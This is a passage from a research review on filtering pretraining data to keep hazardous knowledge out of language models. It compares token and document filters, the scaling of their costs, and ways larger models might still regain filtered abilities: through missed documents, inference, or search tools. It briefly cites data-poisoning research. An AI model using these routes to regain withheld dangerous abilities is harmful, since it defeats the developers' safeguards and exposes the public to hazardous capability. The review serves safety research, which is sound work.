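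Which filter harms general ability less therefore depends on whether the developer is short of compute or data. When compute is the limit, a document filter can slightly improve general ability, because the training steps it frees go to other text. When data is the limit, a token filter does less harm, because it keeps half of each flagged document while a document filter discards all of it. The largest developers are more likely to be short of data, at least for high-quality scientific text.

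### Stricter filters on larger models

Rathi and Radford argue that model size can compensate for a strict filter. A low threshold removes nearly all text in the target domain, medicine, and much other text, but some harmless text always remains. They reason that a sufficiently large model can learn what it needs from this harmless text but has almost nothing from which to learn medicine.

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with token masking at several thresholds. As the models grew, the stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. But stricter filters also made models worse on all text, including the text they wanted to keep.

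The first of these results does not show that the capability cost shrinks with scale. A larger filtered model has a lower loss on biology than a smaller filtered model, but so would nearly any larger model. For the cost to shrink, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size would have to narrow as they grow, and Rathi and Radford don't claim that it does. Their argument is about what a developer with unlimited compute could achieve. A developer with a fixed budget has to account for the extra compute a larger model needs. Masking half of all tokens, the most extreme setting they tried at 521 million parameters, would roughly double the compute needed to reach the same general loss, even if the model would have learned nothing else from the masked tokens.

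They ran the experiment with their best classifier, but present it as evidence that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the threshold is low enough and the model is large enough. A bad classifier set to catch nearly all of the medical text would also flag more harmless text, so the model would lose more capability than it did in their test.

### Errors in the labels

Small losses of accuracy matter most when the classifier is already good. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share of their best classifier's labels before filtering. The unaltered classifier disagreed with the original token labels 11% of the time, and flipping one label in ten raises this to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases in the error rate sharply reduced the slowdown on medicine, while further errors made less and less difference. To get the same protection from a slightly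 worse classifier, a developer therefore has to lower the threshold considerably and accept the resulting loss of other capabilities.

Better classifiers reduce this cost. In another comparison, Rathi and Radford set classifiers of different quality to each remove exactly 20% of tokens. Models trained on data filtered by the better classifiers lost more medical capability for a given loss on other text.

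Random errors probably weaken a filter less than real ones, which tend to cluster. A classifier that misses one label in ten at random leaves medical words thinly scattered through the data, whereas one that wasn't trained on a particular speciality could leave in all of that speciality's text. So the experiment doesn't show how much a large model would learn from a systematic gap in the filter.

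Labels will also be harder to get for larger models. Rathi and Radford used labels from models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which were far more capable than anything they trained, but a frontier developer has no more capable model to turn to. To test an alternative, Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a very weak one. The token-level classifier outperformed its teacher, but the document-level classifier did worse than its teacher. They also trained token classifiers from coarse labels that marked only whole sentences or documents as medical. Filters built this way were slightly less effective than the original and fell further behind as the models grew, one of the few weaknesses in the study that got worse with scale.

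When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than one applied from the start, so a developer has little to gain from filtering only the later part. Filtering from the start also suits a developer who wants a second version of the model for trusted users, since the sensitive material can be trained back in later without starting again.

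### Recognising medical text

One cost did shrink with model size. In Rathi and Radford's probe tests, small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but the gap closed as the models grew.

Small size is therefore probably not the only reason that the 1.5-billion-parameter models Longpre and colleagues tested became worse at recognizing toxicity after toxicity filtering. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to vocabulary, because medical terms are unfamiliar to a model trained without medical text and so are easy to spot, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in a way that a model trained without it hasn't seen.

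Their refusal experiment partially tests this. If unfamiliar words are the signal, a model should refuse medical questions most often when the filter has hidden medical words completely, and least often when many of them remain in other contexts. The results followed that order. The model with blanked tokens refused medical questions most often. The model with masked tokens, which still had the words in its input during training, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model, whose corpus still contained scattered medical words, refused least often. Rathi and Radford repeated the training with three random seeds.

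The document-filtered model did much better when the models were taught to answer medical questions with a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. It rarely refused everyday questions and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model at refusing medical ones. Its earlier failure may have had more to do with learning to write refusals than with recognising medical questions.

The probe results don't fit the explanation very well either. If models recognised medical text by its unfamiliar words, token-filtered models should be best at recognising it at every size, but the small ones were worse at it than unfiltered models. Perhaps a model needs to reach a certain size before it represents unfamiliar words distinctly, but Rathi and Radford did not test this.

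Medicine also uses many ordinary words with a special meaning. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model with blanked tokens described a cold as a lack of heat. It used the everyday meaning of "cold" and missed the medical one, which is the kind of error the explanation predicts for toxic text. The refusal rates combine health questions full of technical terms with those in everyday language. Comparing the two groups would be a better test, and would also show whether a filtered model can recognise a dangerous request from somebody who avoids jargon.

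### Telling one medical subject from another

Token filtering also made models worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as the explanation predicts when the words of both subjects are equally unfamiliar. Document-filtered models distinguished the two about as well as unfiltered models did.

The weakness matters when a developer wants different rules for different parts of a domain, such as answering questions about vaccines while refusing questions about making a virus more contagious. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow this kind of fine control, but they tested this only on their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. Token-filtered models of that size also had trouble separating medical tokens from non-medical ones, but larger models didn't. Larger models could overcome this weakness too, or it could persist because they still haven't read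 the filtered material.

### A possible reversal in larger models

The growing slowdown on medicine suggests that developers of larger models could use gentler filters and lose less of the capabilities they want to keep. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, which they call "U-shaped" scaling, because a sufficiently capable model might acquire the unwanted ability anyway. It might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or pick up what it needs from text supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

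Rathi and Radford found no such turn in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for scaling experiments beyond 7 billion. The cost would depend on how large models learn the filtered material. If they learn it from examples the filter missed, the developer has to lower the filter's threshold, which also removes more harmless text. If they learn it from the prompt, a stricter filter would do little good. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful in that case, because a model that has to work through unfamiliar material step by step gives a monitoring system more to detect.

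## Can a filter that helps a small model hold back a large one?

The medical filtering experiments stop at 1.8 billion parameters, but researchers have tested quality filters on larger models and with much more compute. A quality filter removes text that looks useless, such as spam and garbled pages, to make training more efficient. A safety filter has a different purpose, which is to remove toxic text, dangerous science or text about AI, but it also discards text that a model could have learned from. Several of the quality filter studies found that the best filter for a small model is too strict for a larger one.

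### Compute-limited and data-limited training

Most quality filters are applied to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Pool, a version of the archive that covers everything before 2023, has 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset made from DCLM-Pool, has about 3.8 trillion.

Whether DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are enough depends on the compute available. At the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training takes about 0.3 × tokens² operations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10^26 operations, which would need about 41 trillion tokens. That is 11 passes over the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline, but a sixth of the unfiltered DCLM-Pool. With that much compute, the strict filter would therefore make data the limit instead of compute.

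Many developers train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model costs less to run. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, the same compute would require about 220 trillion tokens, nearly all of DCLM-Pool.

A developer can also be limited by compute overall but by data in one subject. For example, it may have more web pages than it can use but so few virology papers that it needs all of them.

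### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is unlimited. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, filtered them, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered versions. They kept increasing the model size and the number of passes over the data until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and makes a model less likely to memorise repeated text. Their main measure was the average loss on three collections of filtered or machine-written English text, a choice that should, if anything, favour the filtered data.

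They compared five filters on the smallest sample:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar filters | 13% | 87 million |
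| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text was still behind the first four filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the data, and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. Unfiltered text gave better results than even the English-filtered version, although the tests were in English and most of what that filter removes is presumably in other languages.

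DCLM-Baseline left so little text that this alone might have explained its worse result. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered sample still did better. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages overtook the one trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion tokens, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the real text eight to one. They expected the eight-to-one model to overtake it too with more training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from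 it.

The shuffled pages did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a page, because it can't tell from that word whether the rest will make sense. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to overcome this, but it hardly matters for most uses.

### How far away the crossing point is

These small samples exaggerate how short of data a real developer is. A 330-million-parameter model trained on 670 million tokens has about two unique tokens per parameter, a tenth of the compute-optimal number. With larger samples, unfiltered text takes more passes to overtake filtered text. For the billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over the 2-billion-token sample, and ten over the 10-billion-token sample. For an 80-million-parameter model, it never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

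Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these crossing points to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, once assuming 600 tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Under both assumptions, they predicted that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

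Both predictions give about 10^30 operations, but for very different models. Four passes over the pool would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. The extrapolation also spans a factor of more than a billion in compute, since the billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest sample took about 6 × 10^20 operations. The fits are very close to straight lines within the measured range, but we should treat 10^30 as a rough guess at best. It also applies only to RefinedWeb, because comparing all five filters on larger samples would have taken too much compute.

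The researchers list several other limits. They trained only standard "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, and did no post-training. They didn't test mixing in synthetic text or giving better text more weight. Their sample predates most AI-generated web pages, and a small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the whole archive.

### Why larger models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, while a small one has to choose. They illustrate this with a very simple model that predicts an output by multiplying its input by a matrix. The rank of the matrix, r, is roughly the number of independent patterns it can hold. The data come from several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the inputs show which task is which. With unlimited data, the lowest possible squared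 error is

error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ) + noise

where ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data. Each σ² measures how much error the model avoids by learning one pattern, and the patterns are in descending order of this value. The model learns the r most valuable patterns and ignores the rest.

Suppose one useful task makes up 20% of the data, and two kinds of junk make up 50% and 30%. If the patterns are equally strong and don't overlap, their σ² values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A model of rank 2 learns both kinds of junk and nothing about the useful task, and filtering out the junk lets it learn the task fully. A model of rank 3 learns all three patterns even without filtering, so filtering doesn't help it.

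This explains why junk can become harmless as models grow, but not why it helps. Any benefit has to come from information in the junk, as with the shuffled pages. The argument also fails for text that is wrong but looks right. A model of any size will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it is trained on that claim often enough. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. In each subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. Many pages did neither, though, and four subjects are a small sample of 240 trillion tokens.

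### Repeating the best text instead

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores than one pass over a version of RefinedWeb ten times its size, at compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. To get this result, the researchers had to raise the weight decay as they repeated the data.

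The table shows how much repeating data lowers the score of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing. The total number of training tokens is fixed, so fewer passes over the data mean more unique text.

| Passes over the data | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
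| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the best setting in each row, a second pass worsens the result by 0.004 and ten passes worsen it by 0.027. Repeating good text a few times is evidently a decent substitute for new text.

The two studies mostly address different questions. Fang and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens and used the larger dataset only once, whereas Mohri and colleagues repeated both datasets for as long as it helped. Fang and colleagues say that when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would probably beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times. Their larger dataset was also already filtered, so they didn't test raw Common Crawl.

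The measures differ too. DCLM-Baseline's creators chose the examples for its quality classifier by testing candidates against benchmarks, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). That gives the filter an advantage when models are evaluated on benchmarks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might remove knowledge their tests don't cover.

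Repetition also stops working if good text is scarce enough. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments on 100-million-parameter models with as little as 26 million tokens of the best text. Loosening the filter to get more text consistently beat repeating the best text. With equal repetition, however, better text gave lower loss.

### How strict the best filter is

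The idea that the threshold should depend on compute is older than these experiments. In 2021, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) then used results from models that match images to captions to argue that developers should set the threshold according to their compute budget. Those models saw the same data repeatedly, so looser filters could have helped only by reducing repetition.

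*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same trend in language models that saw each document only once. Its method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top few percent. With training runs of up to about 6 × 10^21 operations, the researchers compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens. The best share followed

percentage kept = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

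where C is the training compute. This gives about 4% at 10^20 operations and 22% at 10^23. Of the four shares they tested, 3% was best at the smaller budget, and they projected that 30% would be best at the larger one.

The filtered models had enough text, so a shortage of text can't explain this trend. The trend was also much weaker when the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, so model size seems to matter more than training length. Both findings fit the argument that larger models can use a wider range of text.

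If the formula held at larger scales, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than the largest current runs use. The researchers warn that a different curve might fit better near 100%. Their estimate is far below Mohri and colleagues' 10^30, partly because the comparison starts from a dataset that had already been cleaned and deduplicated. This suggests that the strict filters researchers like to use on top of basic cleaning could stop helping long before raw Common Crawl becomes the best choice.

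### Whether filtering changes the slope

Whether a filter's cost grows with scale depends on whether it changes the scaling exponent. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this directly. They made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates or rewriting, and trained over 2,000 models of up to about 8 billion parameters. For each version, they fitted the law

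loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They found that changing the data altered every part of the law, including both exponents. The best dataset at a small scale was often not the best at a larger one.

One of their filters resembles a safety filter, because it removes pages with offensive or inappropriate content. It raised the exponent for model size and lowered the one for data. For a developer who balances model size and data, the two combine into a single exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β). With the values in an appendix table, filtering lowers this exponent from 0.147 to 0.136, so the capability lost to filtering would grow with scale. But with the values on a plot in the main text, filtering raises it from 0.122 to 0.128, and the loss would shrink. The experiment therefore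 doesn't settle whether the loss from this filter grows or shrinks with scale.

The fitted exponents are hard to trust individually. Ardalani and colleagues found that a higher exponent usually came with a higher coefficient, which has the opposite effect on the loss. The floor E is also implausibly low, between 0.05 and 0.50 for the five filtered datasets on the plot. They started the fit at 1.8, a value from a 2024 re-analysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. If the fitted floor is too low, the exponents have to change to compensate. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that a filter leaves the slope unchanged.

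### What losing tokens costs

Safety filters remove much less text than quality filters. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42% of documents and Tice and colleagues' removed 9.30%, while RefinedWeb removes 87% of the tokens in Common Crawl. The reduction in the amount of text from a safety filter should therefore have only a small effect, which we can estimate with the scaling law.

In the Chinchilla version of the law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the data term is 410.7/D^0.28 nats. If a filter removes a random 5% of ordinary text and the developer has nothing to replace it with, the term grows by about 1.4% (0.95^(−0.28) ≈ 1.014).

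| Training tokens | Data term | Added loss from removing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.536 | 0.008 |
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 0.001 |

The constants from the 2024 re-analysis give 0.007 and 0.0006, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which set of constants we use. Removing 8.42% of the data would add about 0.005 nats at 550 billion tokens, the length of O'Brien and colleagues' runs, and 0.002 nats at 15 trillion.

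The added loss shrinks because each extra token matters less when a model has already seen trillions, but the compute slowdown doesn't shrink with it. A developer without replacement text can make up for the missing tokens by training a slightly larger model, and the size increase can be calculated from the law's term for model size, 406.4/N^0.34. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the filtered model needs about 7% more parameters, which makes the compute slowdown about 1.01. With 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it needs about 8% more, and the slowdown is about 1.03. Both slowdowns are small compared with the other drawbacks of filtering.

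A developer can avoid most of even this loss of capability by repeating some of the remaining text. Fang and colleagues' model lost only 0.004 when it saw all of its text twice, and replacing 5% of the tokens requires far less repetition. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that ordinary scaling laws are less reliable when developers repeat data or select it for quality, so the calculation is only approximate in that case.

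These figures probably understate how much false positives harm large models. If a large model can learn from pages with their words shuffled, it can also learn from a harmless page that a blocklist flagged by mistake. A small model may even benefit from losing such pages, because it has less to fit into its limited capacity. Its gain on general text could then partly hide the damage from filtering. In a larger model, the gain would fade but the damage would remain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the document filter's small gain on general text stayed about the same up to a billion parameters, so there is no clear sign of this fading yet.

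### What losing a subject costs

The calculation treats all tokens as interchangeable. If a filter removes 5% of web pages at random, the other 95% still cover every common subject and most rare ones. But a safety filter removes text about one subject, and a model can't learn how viruses enter cells from additional text about football.

A subject that makes up 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus has 15 billion tokens, and a filter that removed 90% of them would leave 1.5 billion. If the Chinchilla data term applied separately to that subject, the filter would raise it from 0.58 to 1.11 nats, an increase of 0.53. Averaged over all text, the increase would be only about 0.0005 nats, too small to notice. Removing the same number of tokens at random from the whole corpus would raise the loss by even less, about 0.00002 nats.

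The real increase would be smaller than 0.53, because related subjects teach a model some of what it needs. If the filter always leaves 10% of the subject, a corpus ten times larger contains ten times as much of the remaining text, and the gap in the example falls to about 0.28 nats. If the filter leaves nothing, a larger corpus helps only through related subjects. In Mohri and colleagues' matrix example, a larger model doesn't help either, because a model of any rank learns nothing about the useful task once it is gone from the data.

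An appendix to their paper contains another simple model that makes the point more precisely. It assumes that a large, well-trained model answers a question by taking a vote among similar training texts. If a share p of those texts supports the right answer, filtering improves the model's loss on the question by

gain = −ln(p + (1 − p) · R)

where R is the share of wrong texts that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right texts that it keeps. In Mohri and colleagues' check of web pages on medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a side supported the right answer. With p = 0.92, a perfect quality filter, which keeps no wrong texts, gains only 0.08 nats. A filter that thins out right and wrong texts equally has no effect, because the vote comes out the same. But a filter that keeps 10% of the wrong texts and 1% of the right ones adds about 0.54 nats to the loss.

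A safety filter could plausibly do this. A blocklist of technical terms removes research papers and leaves forum posts and news stories, which are more likely to be wrong. The loss of adjacent knowledge would then depend more on whether any accurate text about each point survives than on how much text the filter removes. This is another reason to suspect that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost specialist knowledge that the tests didn't measure.

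*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides some direct evidence from 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 140 billion tokens chosen for similarity to a particular benchmark. The model trained on text resembling PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 82.6% on PIQA but only 27.0% on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing scores 25%. The model trained on text resembling MMLU scored 53.0% on those questions. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens from the same collection, so the gap between their MMLU scores came almost entirely from the subject of the text.

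This selection discarded 90% of the tokens, far more than any safety filter. Models trained on only 140 billion tokens can also barely do better than guessing on MMLU, so the first model might have improved with longer training. The researchers found that choosing the right text helped most on tests of factual knowledge. It reduced the compute needed about tenfold on a set of easy science questions, but less than twofold on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that factual knowledge is concentrated in specific documents, while language skills can come from almost any text. If so, removing those documents should hurt factual knowledge most.

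## Does filtering still keep the unwanted ability out of larger models?

If larger models can recover filtered knowledge, as Rathi and Radford warn they might, developers may need stricter filters and lose more adjacent knowledge.

A model can still acquire filtered knowledge by learning it from documents the filter missed, working it out from related knowledge, or looking it up with a search engine or other tool. A stricter filter misses fewer documents, but it doesn't stop the model from looking the knowledge up, and it stops the model from working it out only if it also removes the related knowledge.

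### The trend up to 5 billion parameters

In published experiments, filtering has set larger models back further in the target domain. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the range to 5 billion in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained models of seven sizes on educational web pages, scientific papers and code. They added four small collections: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. The filtered models trained on the virology papers but not on the other three collections.

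The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model had completed when it reached the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a twofold slowdown, but the ratio comes from a single training run rather than a series of model sizes. As the models grew, the ratio fell on the three removed domains and stayed about the same on general text and virology. At 800 million parameters, filtered models had an average ratio of 0.99 on general text, a slowdown of about 1.01 times.

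Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's skill in any field is mostly general command of language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model also learns things specific to the field, and filtering removes those.

Their largest run used about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The steady result on virology is also weak evidence about adjacent knowledge, because virology has little in common with Lisp or nuclear physics.

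A falling ratio means larger filtered models are further behind unfiltered models of the same size. A larger filtered model can still have more knowledge of the target domain than a smaller one.

### Learning from documents the filter missed

Larger models learn more from rare text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted invented tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens from examples that each compared two of them. In the rarest version, an example appeared about once every 40 million tokens. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks, and they could also solve examples they hadn't seen.

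In a small model, training on ordinary text overwrites what the model learned from a rare example before it sees the next one. Huang and colleagues looked at the neurons most involved in the ordering task. Ordinary text often pushed these neurons in directions that affected the task in a 20-million-parameter model, but it had almost no such effect in a billion-parameter model.

Their theory ranks everything a model could learn by its usefulness, defined as how often it comes up times how much error it removes. A model with room for N patterns keeps the N most useful ones. Suppose usefulness falls with the square of a pattern's rank. A filter that removes 90% of the target text makes its patterns ten times less useful, so a model needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much room to keep them. If room grows with a network's width, and parameters grow with the square of the width, the model needs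 ten times as many parameters. Each tenfold increase in model size would then cancel a tenfold cut in target text, so a developer whose filter caught 90% would need one that caught 99% for a model ten times larger. A different rate of decline would change these numbers, but with any similar decline, a filter that misses some target text only delays learning until models are larger.

Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, and their tasks are much simpler than virology. However, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real facts, where recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training text.

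Shilov and colleagues also argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. In that research, the number of documents the attacker needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a developer with ten times as much text needs a classifier that misses at most a tenth as large a share of the target domain. But the comparison is loose, because poisoned documents can all train the model to give the same simple response, whereas a scientific field consists of thousands of separate facts.

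Retraining experiments have given mixed results on whether larger filtered models need less data to learn the missing subject. The amount needed, as a share of pretraining, shrank with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments but grew in the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues.

### Methods that tolerate missed documents

Shilov and colleagues measured how much models of increasing size learn from unlabelled target text, but their encouraging result is for an alternative to filtering. This method keeps the target text in the training data and reserves a small part of the network for it. Text labelled as target text updates only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled target text can update the whole network, but in practice it mostly updates the reserved part too.

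The test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn as much Spanish as the finished model knows, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the finished model saw. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With plain filtering, leakage is 100% at every size by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

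Roland and colleagues' method works similarly, with a removable module for each domain. They tested it on 800-million-parameter models with only half the training data labelled, so a filter would miss half the target text. On the removed domains, the compute ratio was 0.85 with filtering (a slowdown of only 1.18) and 0.60 with removable modules (a slowdown of 1.67).

These methods could spare adjacent knowledge, because the developer wouldn't need such a low threshold. In a Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues' method removed more biology knowledge than a filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, yet it did less damage to those three subjects. It slowed learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%. That may be a good trade for a developer who cares about science, but the model was very small.

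### Working out what is missing

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no single training document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from text that has passed a filter.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models give a rough measure of how much related data can make up for missing data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Without a filter, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196. In models trained without viral proteins, it still rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). These models must have learned this from other proteins, some of them close relatives of the viral ones.

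In the larger models, filtering hurt predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, meaning how well it does its job. This makes sense if the same physics keeps all proteins folded, while the way viruses infect cells is more specific to them. A filter may therefore be better at removing specialised facts than abilities that depend on general principles.

The average also hides large differences between viruses. About half of the total drop in the largest model came from six of the 31 sets of laboratory results, all six on retroviruses. Filtering made almost no difference on the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally reduced performance more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well, so a growing effect may partly reflect that larger unfiltered models have more ability for filtering to remove.

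The gap widened as language models grew to 5 billion parameters, so inference evidently did not make up for the missing text at those sizes. But Roland and colleagues measured only loss, which mostly tests whether a model can predict the next word immediately. A model that reasons at length before answering might reconstruct more, which their experiment doesn't test.

Blocking inference also sacrifices more useful capability than blocking the other routes. According to *Open Technical Problems*, filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes only a niche topic. To stop a model from inferring the niche topic, the developer also has to remove the adjacent knowledge it would reason from, which legitimate users want.

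### Looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find such facts itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, cites online retrieval as a reason training-time safeguards offer only limited guarantees.

Tools can already make up for some missing knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for two open-weight models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The smaller model scored 10.9% without tools and 17.3% with them, which is higher than the larger model's 14.9% without tools. Some of the gain may come from running code rather than searching. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing had substantially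 improved OpenAI models' scores on biology-risk tests.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, now takes this problem more seriously. In 2025 he argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because anybody could do the same search without it. In autumn 2026 he wrote that this view had relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. He now worries that his paper made filtering look too good, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. He has no new measurement to support this judgement, but he has more experience with these filters than most people.

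A model that can search the web can still find a paper online, however low the filter's threshold is set. Lowering the threshold could stop the model from using the paper only by removing the general biology needed to understand it, which would make the model useless to biologists. A company that hosts its own model can instead restrict or monitor the model's searches without reducing what it knows. The developer can't do this once people can download the model.

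### What OpenAI and Moonshot have disclosed

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not, so they concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

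This comparison mainly tests the effect of the halving, though *Open Technical Problems* cites it as a case of ineffective filtering. If o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters, which is plausible, the comparison can't show how well those filters worked. Halving the data on a subject should have little effect anyway. By the Chinchilla data term, halving a subject's 15 billion tokens adds about 0.12 nats to the loss on that subject, compared with 0.53 nats for removing 90% of them. The two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained on all the data.

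The effect is clearer in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer, Moonshot AI, describes as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed text and training tasks related to hacking. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

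Nobody has independently verified these scores. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a later phase of training on selected text, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test pretraining filters, and the model may already have learned a lot about hacking before mid-training began. Moonshot says it kept general coding skills intact, but the press reports give no scores for them, so how much the removal weakened them is unknown.

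### Anthropic's experience

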